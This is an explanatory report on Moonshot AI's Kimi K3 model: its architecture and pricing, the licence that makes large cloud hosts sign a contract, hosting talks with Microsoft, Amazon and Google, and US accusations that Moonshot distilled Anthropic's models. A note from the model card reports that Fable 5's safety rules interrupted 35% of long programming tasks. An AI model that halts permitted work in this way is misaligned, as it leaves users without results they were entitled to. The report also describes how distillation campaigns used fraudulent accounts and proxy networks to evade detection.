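# The 2026 talks between Moonshot AI and Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi K3

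## How American clouds came to offer Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On 26 August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over offering K3 on their clouds, which rent computing power to other businesses. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue. By December 2025 each of the three companies had put an earlier Moonshot model on sale under a licence that gave Moonshot no claim to the revenue, alongside models from other Chinese developers.

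### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, former classmates at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Moonshot in March 2023. Yang, who runs the company, has a doctorate in machine learning and previously worked at Google Brain and at FAIR, Meta's research lab. Moonshot's best-known product is the chatbot Kimi, which runs on models of the same name. Sales were modest until recently. The Next Web (2026) put Kimi's annualised revenue (current recurring sales projected over a year) at $100 million at the start of March 2026 and at more than $200 million by the end of April.

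Investors have supplied much larger sums. They include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's biggest internet companies, and the venture firm 5Y Capital, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026). In May 2026, news reports said Moonshot had raised about $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion, its largest round up to then. Song, in *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*, named the venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan as lead investor and the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile among the participants. The news came from a social-media post by an advisory firm that had worked on the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). A month later, people familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30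 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) that the round was still about to close, while Moonshot had already begun talks about the next one.

Moonshot AI was valued at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to Digital Today, which cited the technology site TechCrunch. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) put the valuation at around $50 billion by October 2026.

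Moonshot is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In March 2026 it was in early talks with Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation about a Hong Kong listing, according to China Daily's sources. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company had since filed its application, after an overhaul to unwind its overseas holding-company structure. In September the company was reportedly weighing a second listing in Shanghai, which Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed to its need for cash and a crowded queue of listings in Hong Kong. In October the target date was early 2027, according to Kitson and Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Preparing to go public gives Moonshot an obvious reason to want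 income from the places where its models already run.

### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine what text it produces from its input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so a cloud company can offer those models only by agreement with the developer. Moonshot posts its weights on Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone may download them, which makes its models "open-weight". The term is looser than "open source", because the licence may still restrict how a business uses the model.

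Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it takes a lot of hardware for a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking, the Moonshot model that all three American clouds adopted in late 2025. The model has about a trillion weights and uses some 32 billion of them at each step (Savage, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry*). Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights, but a trillion of these still fill about half a terabyte, which is more than six graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold.

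Hosts measure the use of a model in tokens, the words or fragments of words that it reads and writes. They charge one price for input tokens, the text a customer sends, and a higher price for output tokens, the text the model writes back. They list both prices per million tokens.

### Three routes to a cloud customer

A business that wants to use Kimi without buying its own chips can get it from an American cloud in three ways, which differ in who runs the model, who sends the bill and who handles the data.

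The simplest option for the customer is a managed API, an interface through which the customer's programs send requests to a model run by the cloud company. The industry also calls this "model as a service". Amazon sells such access through a catalogue named Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry and Google through Model Garden. The cloud company installs the weights on its own machines, answers the requests and charges per token. Microsoft labels these models "Direct from Azure", after its cloud, and promises buyers a single licence, unified billing and "no third-party dependencies" in its catalogue entry *Kimi-K2.7-Code*. Prompts and answers need not leave the cloud company's systems, and Moonshot has no part in the exchange, because the weights are a file that can be run without a connection to the developer. For one Kimi model, Amazon also keeps each request within the region the customer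 has chosen, such as Ohio, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a page in the documentation of its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

In other cases the cloud company only sells access to the model, and a partner runs it. Fireworks AI, an American company that specialises in inference, offers more than 20 open models this way through Microsoft's catalogue. Microsoft handles procurement, identity checks and billing, while Fireworks supplies the software and computing capacity, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). In the catalogue entry for one such model, *FW-Kimi-K2-Thinking*, Microsoft classes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave its systems, that its commitments about where data stays do not apply, and that customers must judge whether the sharing fits their compliance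 rules. Microsoft has offered Kimi K2 Thinking under both arrangements, so the entry a customer selects determines which company processes their prompts.

With self-deployment, the customer runs the model and does the engineering work that this requires. In Google's catalogue, for instance, the customer opens the model's page, clicks a button to deploy it, and gets a copy on rented machines. TechNode names vLLM and SGLang as common programs for running models this way, and Moonshot lists both in its technical documentation. The cloud company bills for the machines, typically by the hour, even when no one sends the model a request. Prompts stay on the machines that the customer rents and configures, so neither Moonshot nor a partner company receives them.

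The choice of route also matters to a developer who wants a revenue share, in which the host pays the developer a percentage of what customers spend on the model. Customers pay by the token for both kinds of managed API, so the developer's share is easy to calculate. With self-deployment, they pay for machine time, and the bill would look the same for a different model of the same size.

### Kimi K2 in the three catalogues

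Moonshot published the weights of the first K2 model in July 2025 and those of K2 Thinking in November. The later model reasons step by step and can use outside tools, such as a search engine, 200 to 300 times in a row without human help. Google, the quickest of the three clouds, released a managed API for K2 Thinking on 13 November 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and also let customers deploy the model themselves.

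Amazon followed on 2 December, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced the company's largest single expansion of the catalogue so far. Four of the 18 models were Chinese: K2 Thinking, MiniMax's M2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The rest came from Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Microsoft made K2 Thinking available six days later, 25 days after Google's release, and hosted the model itself.

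Amazon's next batch of models was all Chinese. On 10 February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and two versions of GLM 4.7, from the Beijing company Zhipu. AWS called them "the most capable open weights models available today" and advertised their low cost. The models had gone live earlier without notice. Koo, in *AWS Silently Releases Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 Models to Bedrock*, described finding them while running a script that lists the catalogue. He was pleased that K2.5 could read images and use tools, and that he could pay for it with his existing AWS credits. Because he didn't need a separate Moonshot account, the model's Chinese origin made no practical difference to how a developer like him bought it.

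Google's catalogue had the same mix. Google Cloud later published a schedule for retiring managed open models, and 12 of its 16 entries are Chinese: four DeepSeek models, four Qwen models, two GLM models, one MiniMax model and Moonshot's K2 Thinking.

Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, kept up with Moonshot's releases most closely and had the widest choice of Kimi models just before K3. After K2 Thinking it added K2.5, then K2.6 in a version dated 20 April 2026 (Microsoft, *Kimi-K2.6*), and then the programming model K2.7 Code in a version dated 15 June. In August, Amazon's price list still had only K2 Thinking and K2.5.

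The prices in AWS's list, *Amazon Bedrock*, show why customers were interested. The figures below are in dollars per million tokens for Amazon's standard service in its eastern US regions.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 0.62 | 1.85 |
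| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 5.50 | 33.00 |

Summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens costs about 1.1 cents with K2 Thinking and about 12 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and much stronger, so the comparison mainly shows what a customer could save on work that does not need the best model. Amazon charges more for Kimi in other parts of the world. In Mumbai, for example, K2 Thinking costs $0.71 per million input tokens and $2.94 per million output tokens. Amazon also charges half price for requests that can wait and 75% extra for urgent ones.

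Microsoft launched K2 Thinking at the same $0.60 and $2.50. LLM Reference's *Kimi K2 Thinking on GCP Vertex AI*, a third-party comparison, lists the same prices for Google and Fireworks. Four companies with different machines and costs are unlikely to have set the same two prices independently. They probably all adopted one going rate, in which case their margins on the model differed.

### What the K2 licence required of a host

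None of these hosts owed Moonshot a share of that price. Moonshot released the K2 models under a slightly modified version of the MIT licence, which is widely used for open-source software and permits almost any use. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants everyone the right, "free of charge", to use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, provided that they include the copyright notice. The only condition Moonshot added is that a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface.

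The condition requires credit and uses money only as a measure of size, so the licence did not entitle Moonshot to any of what customers spent on K2 Thinking through Bedrock. When the first K2 model appeared, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised the clause on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. "Badgeware" is software whose users have to show the maker's brand. The duty was light for a cloud company, since listing the model by name in its catalogue arguably fulfils it. Later models kept the arrangement. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists that model under the Modified MIT License, and NVIDIA lists K2.6 under the same licence.

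A host could still have agreed to pay. In its K2.5 documentation, AWS says that access through Bedrock counts as access through "Certified Inference Partners", a category not found in the K2 licence. The phrase may reflect a separate understanding between Amazon and Moonshot, or it may be left over from other terms of use. AWS does not explain the phrase or mention any payment in that documentation.

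For K3, Moonshot replaced this licence with one that requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with it before any commercial use, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day the weights were released. By August 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had been selling Kimi models to their customers for most of a year, and the public licence had never required them to share the revenue. The new element in the talks was a contract under which they would pay Moonshot.

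## July 2026: Kimi K3 and a licence that made large hosts sign a contract

Moonshot released K3 in two steps, eleven days apart. On 16 July 2026 it announced the model and began selling access through its own apps and its own API. On 27 July it published the weights, together with the new licence. In between, Moonshot was the only place to buy K3. (China Daily (2026) dated the release to Friday 17 July, when Moonshot was promoting K3 at an AI conference in Shanghai.)

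The gap was the idea of vLLM (2026), the open-source project behind one of the programs that hosts use to run models. Its developers had found that a launch date tends to move while a company is still finishing its product, which makes things harder for volunteers who must have their software ready the same day. With the model frozen and a public deadline set, they could test and tune their software. A few "trusted partners", each approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team, tried it out before the weights were public. So Moonshot was already choosing among hosts before anyone had seen the licence.

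The delay also left outsiders unable to verify the model's size or reproduce its test scores, as The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* pointed out. The files that appeared on 27 July settled the question of size.

### How K3 works

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the largest open model from another developer. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two further experts process every token. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total, for each token, according to the model card that Moonshot AI published with the weights.

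The computation a host needs for each token depends on the number of active weights, and K3 has a little over three times as many of those as K2 Thinking. The host also has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase or several long novels. In an ordinary language model, each layer stores data for every token it has read, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Sixty-nine of K3's 93 layers instead use a method Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers keep the token-by-token record, which lets the model look up exact passages. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), this mixture makes the million-token context practical.

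The running summary complicates prefix caching, a common way for hosts to save money by storing the results of processing repeated text and reusing them. A coding assistant, for instance, resends the instructions, the files and the conversation so far with each new message. K3 overwrites its summary with every token, so the host needs a copy made exactly where the repeated text ends. Saving copies at every possible point would fill the memory. Moonshot and the vLLM developers worked out a scheme that saves a copy at the end of each prompt and, if the host wishes, at regular intervals such as every 32,000 tokens.

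### Test results

Moonshot AI conceded in its 16 July announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers agreed. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that K3 scored 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it third. K3 did rank first for building the visible part of websites on Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. The Decoder noted that no Chinese model had led that ranking before.

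| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Arena, website code (rating from votes) | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2, office work (rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,600 |
| DeepSWE, programming (per cent, Moonshot's table) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's only about 57% of the time.

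In Moonshot's table, K3 beats Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. According to notes on the model card, Fable 5's safety rules interrupted 35% of those tasks and passed them to a fallback, which may have lowered its score. On the toughest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, The Decoder reported that K3 solved only about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%.

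The ranking mattered to cloud companies mostly because K3 was the strongest model they could download. The models ahead of it belonged to companies that keep their weights private.

### What Moonshot charged

Moonshot set its own price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was five times K2 Thinking's input price on the American clouds and six times its output price. Summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens costs 6 cents with K3, compared with about 1 cent for K2 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real bill is higher because K3 always reasons before it answers, and the reasoning counts as output. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that on a test of long office tasks, the model took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

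In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Gordon (2026) compared K3's output price with $4.40 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Fable 5. Axios, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), described K3's pricing as closer to that of Anthropic's mid-range models than to the deeply discounted pricing of earlier Kimi releases.

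Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, but $0.30 for input it has already processed and stored. It reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work is stored in this way. At exactly 90%, the average input price is $0.57. A rival host that cached less well would have to fully process text for which Moonshot's customers pay a tenth of the list price, so matching Moonshot's prices requires good caching as well as the weights.

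### Sixteen GPUs for one copy

Moonshot published the weights in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight, so 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores a shared scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, as Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* describes for an earlier Kimi model. At eight bits per group, this adds about 0.09 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and the remaining 0.07 probably comes from parts of the model outside the experts, which Moonshot seems to have kept at higher precision.

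To run the model at a useful speed, a host has to hold all of this in the memory of its graphics chips (GPUs). The standard AI server has eight GPUs. With NVIDIA's B200 chips, that gives it 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA, and Google Cloud lists the same figure for the B200 server it rents out, the A4.

| Machine | GPUs | GPU memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 server (Google's A4) | 8 | 1,440 GB | 120 GB too little |
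| Two B200 servers | 16 | 2,880 GB | 1,320 GB |
| One server with newer B300 chips | 8 | 2,100 GB | 540 GB |

K3 exceeds the memory of one A4 by less than a tenth. Each machine has eight GPUs, so the next step up is 16, the number in the recipe that Google Cloud published for its customers. Google's stated reason is that the model exceeds the memory of most single machines. The recipe splits the work across all 16 chips, which have to exchange results constantly, so it also calls for a special fast network between the two servers. The chips also need the remaining memory to store the text of every conversation in progress.

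A single B300 server can hold the model, though vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit". vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, gives eight chips of that generation as the minimum and advises several machines for production traffic. For the older H200 chip, NVIDIA's recipe uses 32 GPUs. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs, linked by fast connections, because K3 runs more efficiently when its experts are spread across many chips.

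Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, tested K3 on two B200 servers with 16 GPUs in total. With 32 requests running at once, each with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 2,048, the servers produced 298 output tokens per second, or about nine per user. At Moonshot's list prices, the input and output processed in an hour would cost about $29. A company that kept both servers busy day and night would therefore save money over Moonshot's API only if it paid less than $29 an hour for them, or $1.81 per GPU. Lambda's setup was basic, and a well-tuned installation would do better. vLLM's developers, for instance, tripled the speed for a single user by having a small model draft tokens for K3 to check.

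Few companies have enough work to keep 16 GPUs busy at night, and an idle GPU costs as much as a busy one. A host can fill its machines with requests from thousands of customers. Companies with strict rules about where their data goes may still find it worthwhile to run K3 themselves, but a managed API is the practical choice for most businesses. The licence's new clause applies to the companies that sell these APIs.

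### What the licence requires

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published alongside the weights, starts with the same broad permission as the K2 licence and the same duty to pass on the copyright notice. It also requires users to comply with the law.

The second section covers "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving a third party access to a language model in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API meets this definition because the customer decides what to send. The definition excludes selling a finished product in which the model only powers particular features. It also excludes passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts, as OpenRouter does by connecting customers to many hosts.

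A company needs a contract with Moonshot if it or any of its affiliates runs a business of this kind and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. It must sign "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". This also applies if the company fine-tunes K3 and sells the result under another name, because the result is a derivative work.

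The $20 million threshold counts all of the group's revenue, including what it earns from groceries or advertising, so a large company with a tiny API business exceeds it. The word "any" probably means that one year above the threshold is enough, even if revenue falls afterwards. A company that meets both tests needs the contract for every commercial use of K3. A cloud company that met them would have to sign even to put K3 inside a spreadsheet program, which is not a model service.

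Interconnected, a blog on technology and business, called the threshold "comically low" and noted that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. Twenty million dollars a year is a modest sum for a company that rents out GPUs.

The third section repeats the branding duty from the K2 licence, with the same thresholds and the new name. Its revenue limit is $20 million a month and counts only the product's own revenue, so it is at least twelve times as high as the contract limit. The duty falls mainly on makers of successful apps. Gordon reported that the programming tool Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent. If a similar tool ran on K3 and earned $25 million a month, its maker would have to show the name but would not need a contract, as long as the group sold no API access to models.

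The licence exempts two kinds of use from both duties. The first is internal use, meaning use that does not give third parties access to the software, its outputs or its abilities. The second is use through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The licence does not define this term, which AWS had already used for K2.5, or specify how a host becomes a partner.

The licence does not specify the terms of the separate agreement. It sets no price or percentage, gives Moonshot no deadline for answering, and does not oblige Moonshot to agree. The share of up to 30% that Reuters reported in August was therefore a negotiating position. Under the licence, Moonshot could have asked for more, a fixed fee, or nothing.

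A cloud company worried about legal claims would have to ask for protection in its contract, because Moonshot does not warrant that K3 is free of infringement. Such disclaimers are normal for free software, but Moonshot's also covers the model's outputs. Anthropic had by then accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

### A small host, an internal user and Amazon

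Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 million rents 16 GPUs and sells access to K3. It runs a model service but is below the threshold, so it owes Moonshot nothing and does not have to tell Moonshot what it is doing.

Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company hosted the model from the day the weights came out, without a partner deal. The licence allows this as long as Umans and its affiliates stay under $20 million. A host that grows past the limit must sign a contract to keep selling K3.

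A bank that installs K3 on rented machines so that its staff can search contracts is using it internally and owes nothing, however large the bank is. If it sends customers letters drafted by K3, the exemption no longer applies because outputs reach third parties, but the bank still needs no contract with Moonshot unless someone in its group sells access to models. Moonshot gets no licence fee from such a company, but it has looked for other ways to reach business clients. In September it started a programme with Chinese IT service providers, in which joint teams of engineers install its technology at clients' sites, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Expands Enterprise Push Through IT Services Partnerships* (2026).

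Amazon meets both tests, because Bedrock is a model service under the licence's definition and Amazon's revenue is many thousands of times the threshold. Amazon could not avoid the clause by setting up a small subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts. It has to reach an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3 through Bedrock as it sells K2 Thinking. Its engineers may try K3 internally, but if they used it to write code for a product that Amazon sells, the outputs would reach third parties and Amazon would need the contract. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft and Google.

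Self-deployment is harder to judge because the licence does not define when it counts as commercial use by the cloud company. When a customer rents bare machines from Amazon and installs K3, the customer uses the software and Amazon only supplies the machines. A catalogue with a button that installs K3 on paid machines comes closer to commercial use by the cloud company. In its recipe, Google tells customers to read the licence and make sure their own deployment complies.

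### Open source or open weight

The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular groups or kinds of business. By that standard the K3 licence is not open source, since large model hosts need Moonshot's consent to use K3 commercially. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" instead, but Gordon quotes a press release in which the company calls K3 its "most powerful open-source coding model to date".

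Others in China freely called K3 open source. The Beijing government did so in the title of *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) also described the licence as a modified MIT licence. K2 had a modified MIT licence, but Moonshot dropped that name for K3, and a host relying on the description would miss the duty to sign a contract.

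Users argued about the licence on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. One objected that K3 was not open weight, because a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs permission to serve it. Another thought it natural for Moonshot to protect an expensive model from very large companies that could make a lot of money with it. The first user replied that the hardware costs around $1 million, so companies small enough to be exempt could not afford to run K3. This overstates the problem, since a small host can rent the GPUs. "Open weight" still seems the right term, because anyone can download the files and most people can use them freely.

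The same user suspected that the need for permission would keep prices up, and pointed out that the hosts on OpenRouter all charged about the same. Willison had counted seven of them on the day of the release, most charging exactly Moonshot's prices of $3 and $15. But the big hosts had also charged identical prices for K2 Thinking, which they could sell without permission, so matching prices are weak evidence that the licence was limiting competition.

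## July 2026: the US accusations against Moonshot and the sanctions threatened

In the eleven days between the announcement of K3 and the release of its weights, two senior US officials accused Chinese developers of stealing American technology, and one of them named Moonshot. They raised the possibility of an Entity List designation, which restricts exports to a company, and of blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The difference mattered greatly to any cloud company considering paying Moonshot a share of its revenue, because blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to make such payments. By early December 2026 the United States had imposed neither penalty on Moonshot.

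### The allegations

Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) linked K3 to a sell-off in American technology shares the week before, similar to the one after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in a Fox Business interview on 21 July. He said the administration supported open-source models but not intellectual property theft, according to MeriTalk. He also said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*, but said officials would review the findings over the coming weeks. In a post on X that week, quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the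 table" when covert distillation by Chinese firms amounted to theft.

In a post on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had "developed a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, as quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. He also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as writing in the same post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

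Kratsios's office advises the president and cannot impose either penalty. Bessent's department administers blocking sanctions, so his threat carried more legal weight, although he was less specific about who had done what. The Commerce Department maintains the Entity List.

### How distillation through a paid API works

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic called the technique widely used and legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

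To distil a competitor's model, a developer needs only the API access that a paying customer gets, not the model's weights. The developer writes a large number of tasks, such as bugs to fix in a program, sends them through the API and stores the answers. It then discards the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs and keeping those that work. Finally, it trains its own model to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.

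A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. DeepSeek had Claude evaluate answers and used the results as rewards in training, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favor of sanctions.

Anthropic had accused Moonshot of such a campaign five months before Kratsios did. On 23 February 2026 it announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's share was more than 3.4 million. Moonshot's exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and operating a computer, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

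Collecting data on this scale is cheap for a company of Moonshot's size. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, they would total 6.8 billion tokens. Even at the $50 per million that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5's output, that would cost $340,000, excluding input.

### The traces it leaves

The best evidence of distillation is in the records of the company that sold access to the model. Someone using a model for ordinary work does not usually send thousands of similar prompts around the clock, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for such patterns.

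The campaigns made this harder by buying access through commercial proxy services. Just Security reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. According to TechInformed, Anthropic tied part of the traffic to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's records.

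Traces in the finished model are weaker evidence. A watermark, in the strict sense, is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in its model's text, and a second model trained on enough of that text may pick it up. Bessent may have meant this or something looser, such as a Chinese model that introduces itself as Claude. A model can learn to do this from the many Claude conversations people have posted online, so such an introduction does not prove that the developer ran a campaign.

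### Whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable

Anthropic's February announcement came before K3 and concerned earlier versions of Claude. It therefore supports the claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models, but not the claim that Moonshot used Fable for K3. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to make K3, as Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

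Chow reported that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, so the model existed at least 34 days before Moonshot announced K3. The first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, usually takes months for a model of K3's size, so Fable 5's answers probably came too late for most of it. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good examples, and a few weeks could be enough to add Fable 5's answers at that stage.

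Anthropic later confirmed in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that one case of illicit distillation had involved Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's strongest. This makes Kratsios's account more plausible, but it does not establish what Moonshot used to build K3.

Moonshot denied the accusation and told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The published files partly support this claim. They show that K3 has unusual attention layers, which help explain how it handles very long texts with a manageable amount of computation.

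However, Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and still trained it on Claude's answers, and the weights do not come with a list of the training data. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. To settle the question, someone would have to compare Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data, and neither is public. So far, the evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable for K3.

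Beijing first responded directly on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, when China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected to what it called fabricated grounds for sanctions. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* reported that the ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note on the tension between the ministry's denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models and its argument that companies in both countries commonly distil.

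### The chips in Thailand

GB300 servers belong to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. The US government had reaffirmed the ban in a May memo. If Moonshot bought such servers, the seller probably broke US export rules, no matter where the servers were located.

Renting servers is different from buying chips. Chinese developers have long used data centres in Southeast Asia, sometimes carrying their training data there, Just Security reports. The rules for chips outside China were also unsettled, because the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing a Biden-era regulation on global access to AI chips without publishing the promised replacement, Malay Mail (2026) reported. This may have allowed companies to export chips to the foreign branches of Chinese firms. Kratsios alleged both a purchase and access in Thailand, and the purchase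 is the more serious charge.

Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to a request for comment at the time. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to the summary of an article by Stan (2026) in *White House*.

### What an Entity List designation forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Entity List to control exports, and explains the rules in *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). Exporters need a government licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology that are covered by US export rules and specified in the company's entry. For many companies, the entry specifies everything those rules cover, and officials start from a presumption that they will refuse a licence.

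The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to, not proof of a crime. Just Security considers the standard low and argues that Anthropic's evidence already meets it for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

A listing would mainly hurt Moonshot's ability to buy chips. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the GB300, to Chinese companies case by case. A listing with a presumption of denial would close that route, but it would not by itself stop Moonshot from renting chips abroad.

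A listing would affect an American cloud company much less. The bureau states that a US company may deal with a listed company and buy from it. The bureau has no authority over imports, and export rules do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers to a listed company. Amazon could therefore keep running a model it had already downloaded and send Moonshot its share, because neither act exports anything to Moonshot.

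Engineering cooperation would raise more export-control problems. Amazon would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished software for running K3 on Amazon's chips if export rules covered that software. It might need one even to show the source code to Moonshot's engineers at an office in Seattle, since the bureau can treat such a disclosure as an export.

A host would also have to be careful about what its payments financed, because anyone who finances an item knowing that it was exported illegally breaks the rules. Paying an ordinary royalty does not break them, but making a payment that the host knew would buy smuggled GB300 servers might. The bureau treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" and advises caution, so some companies would probably reject a deal that the law allowed.

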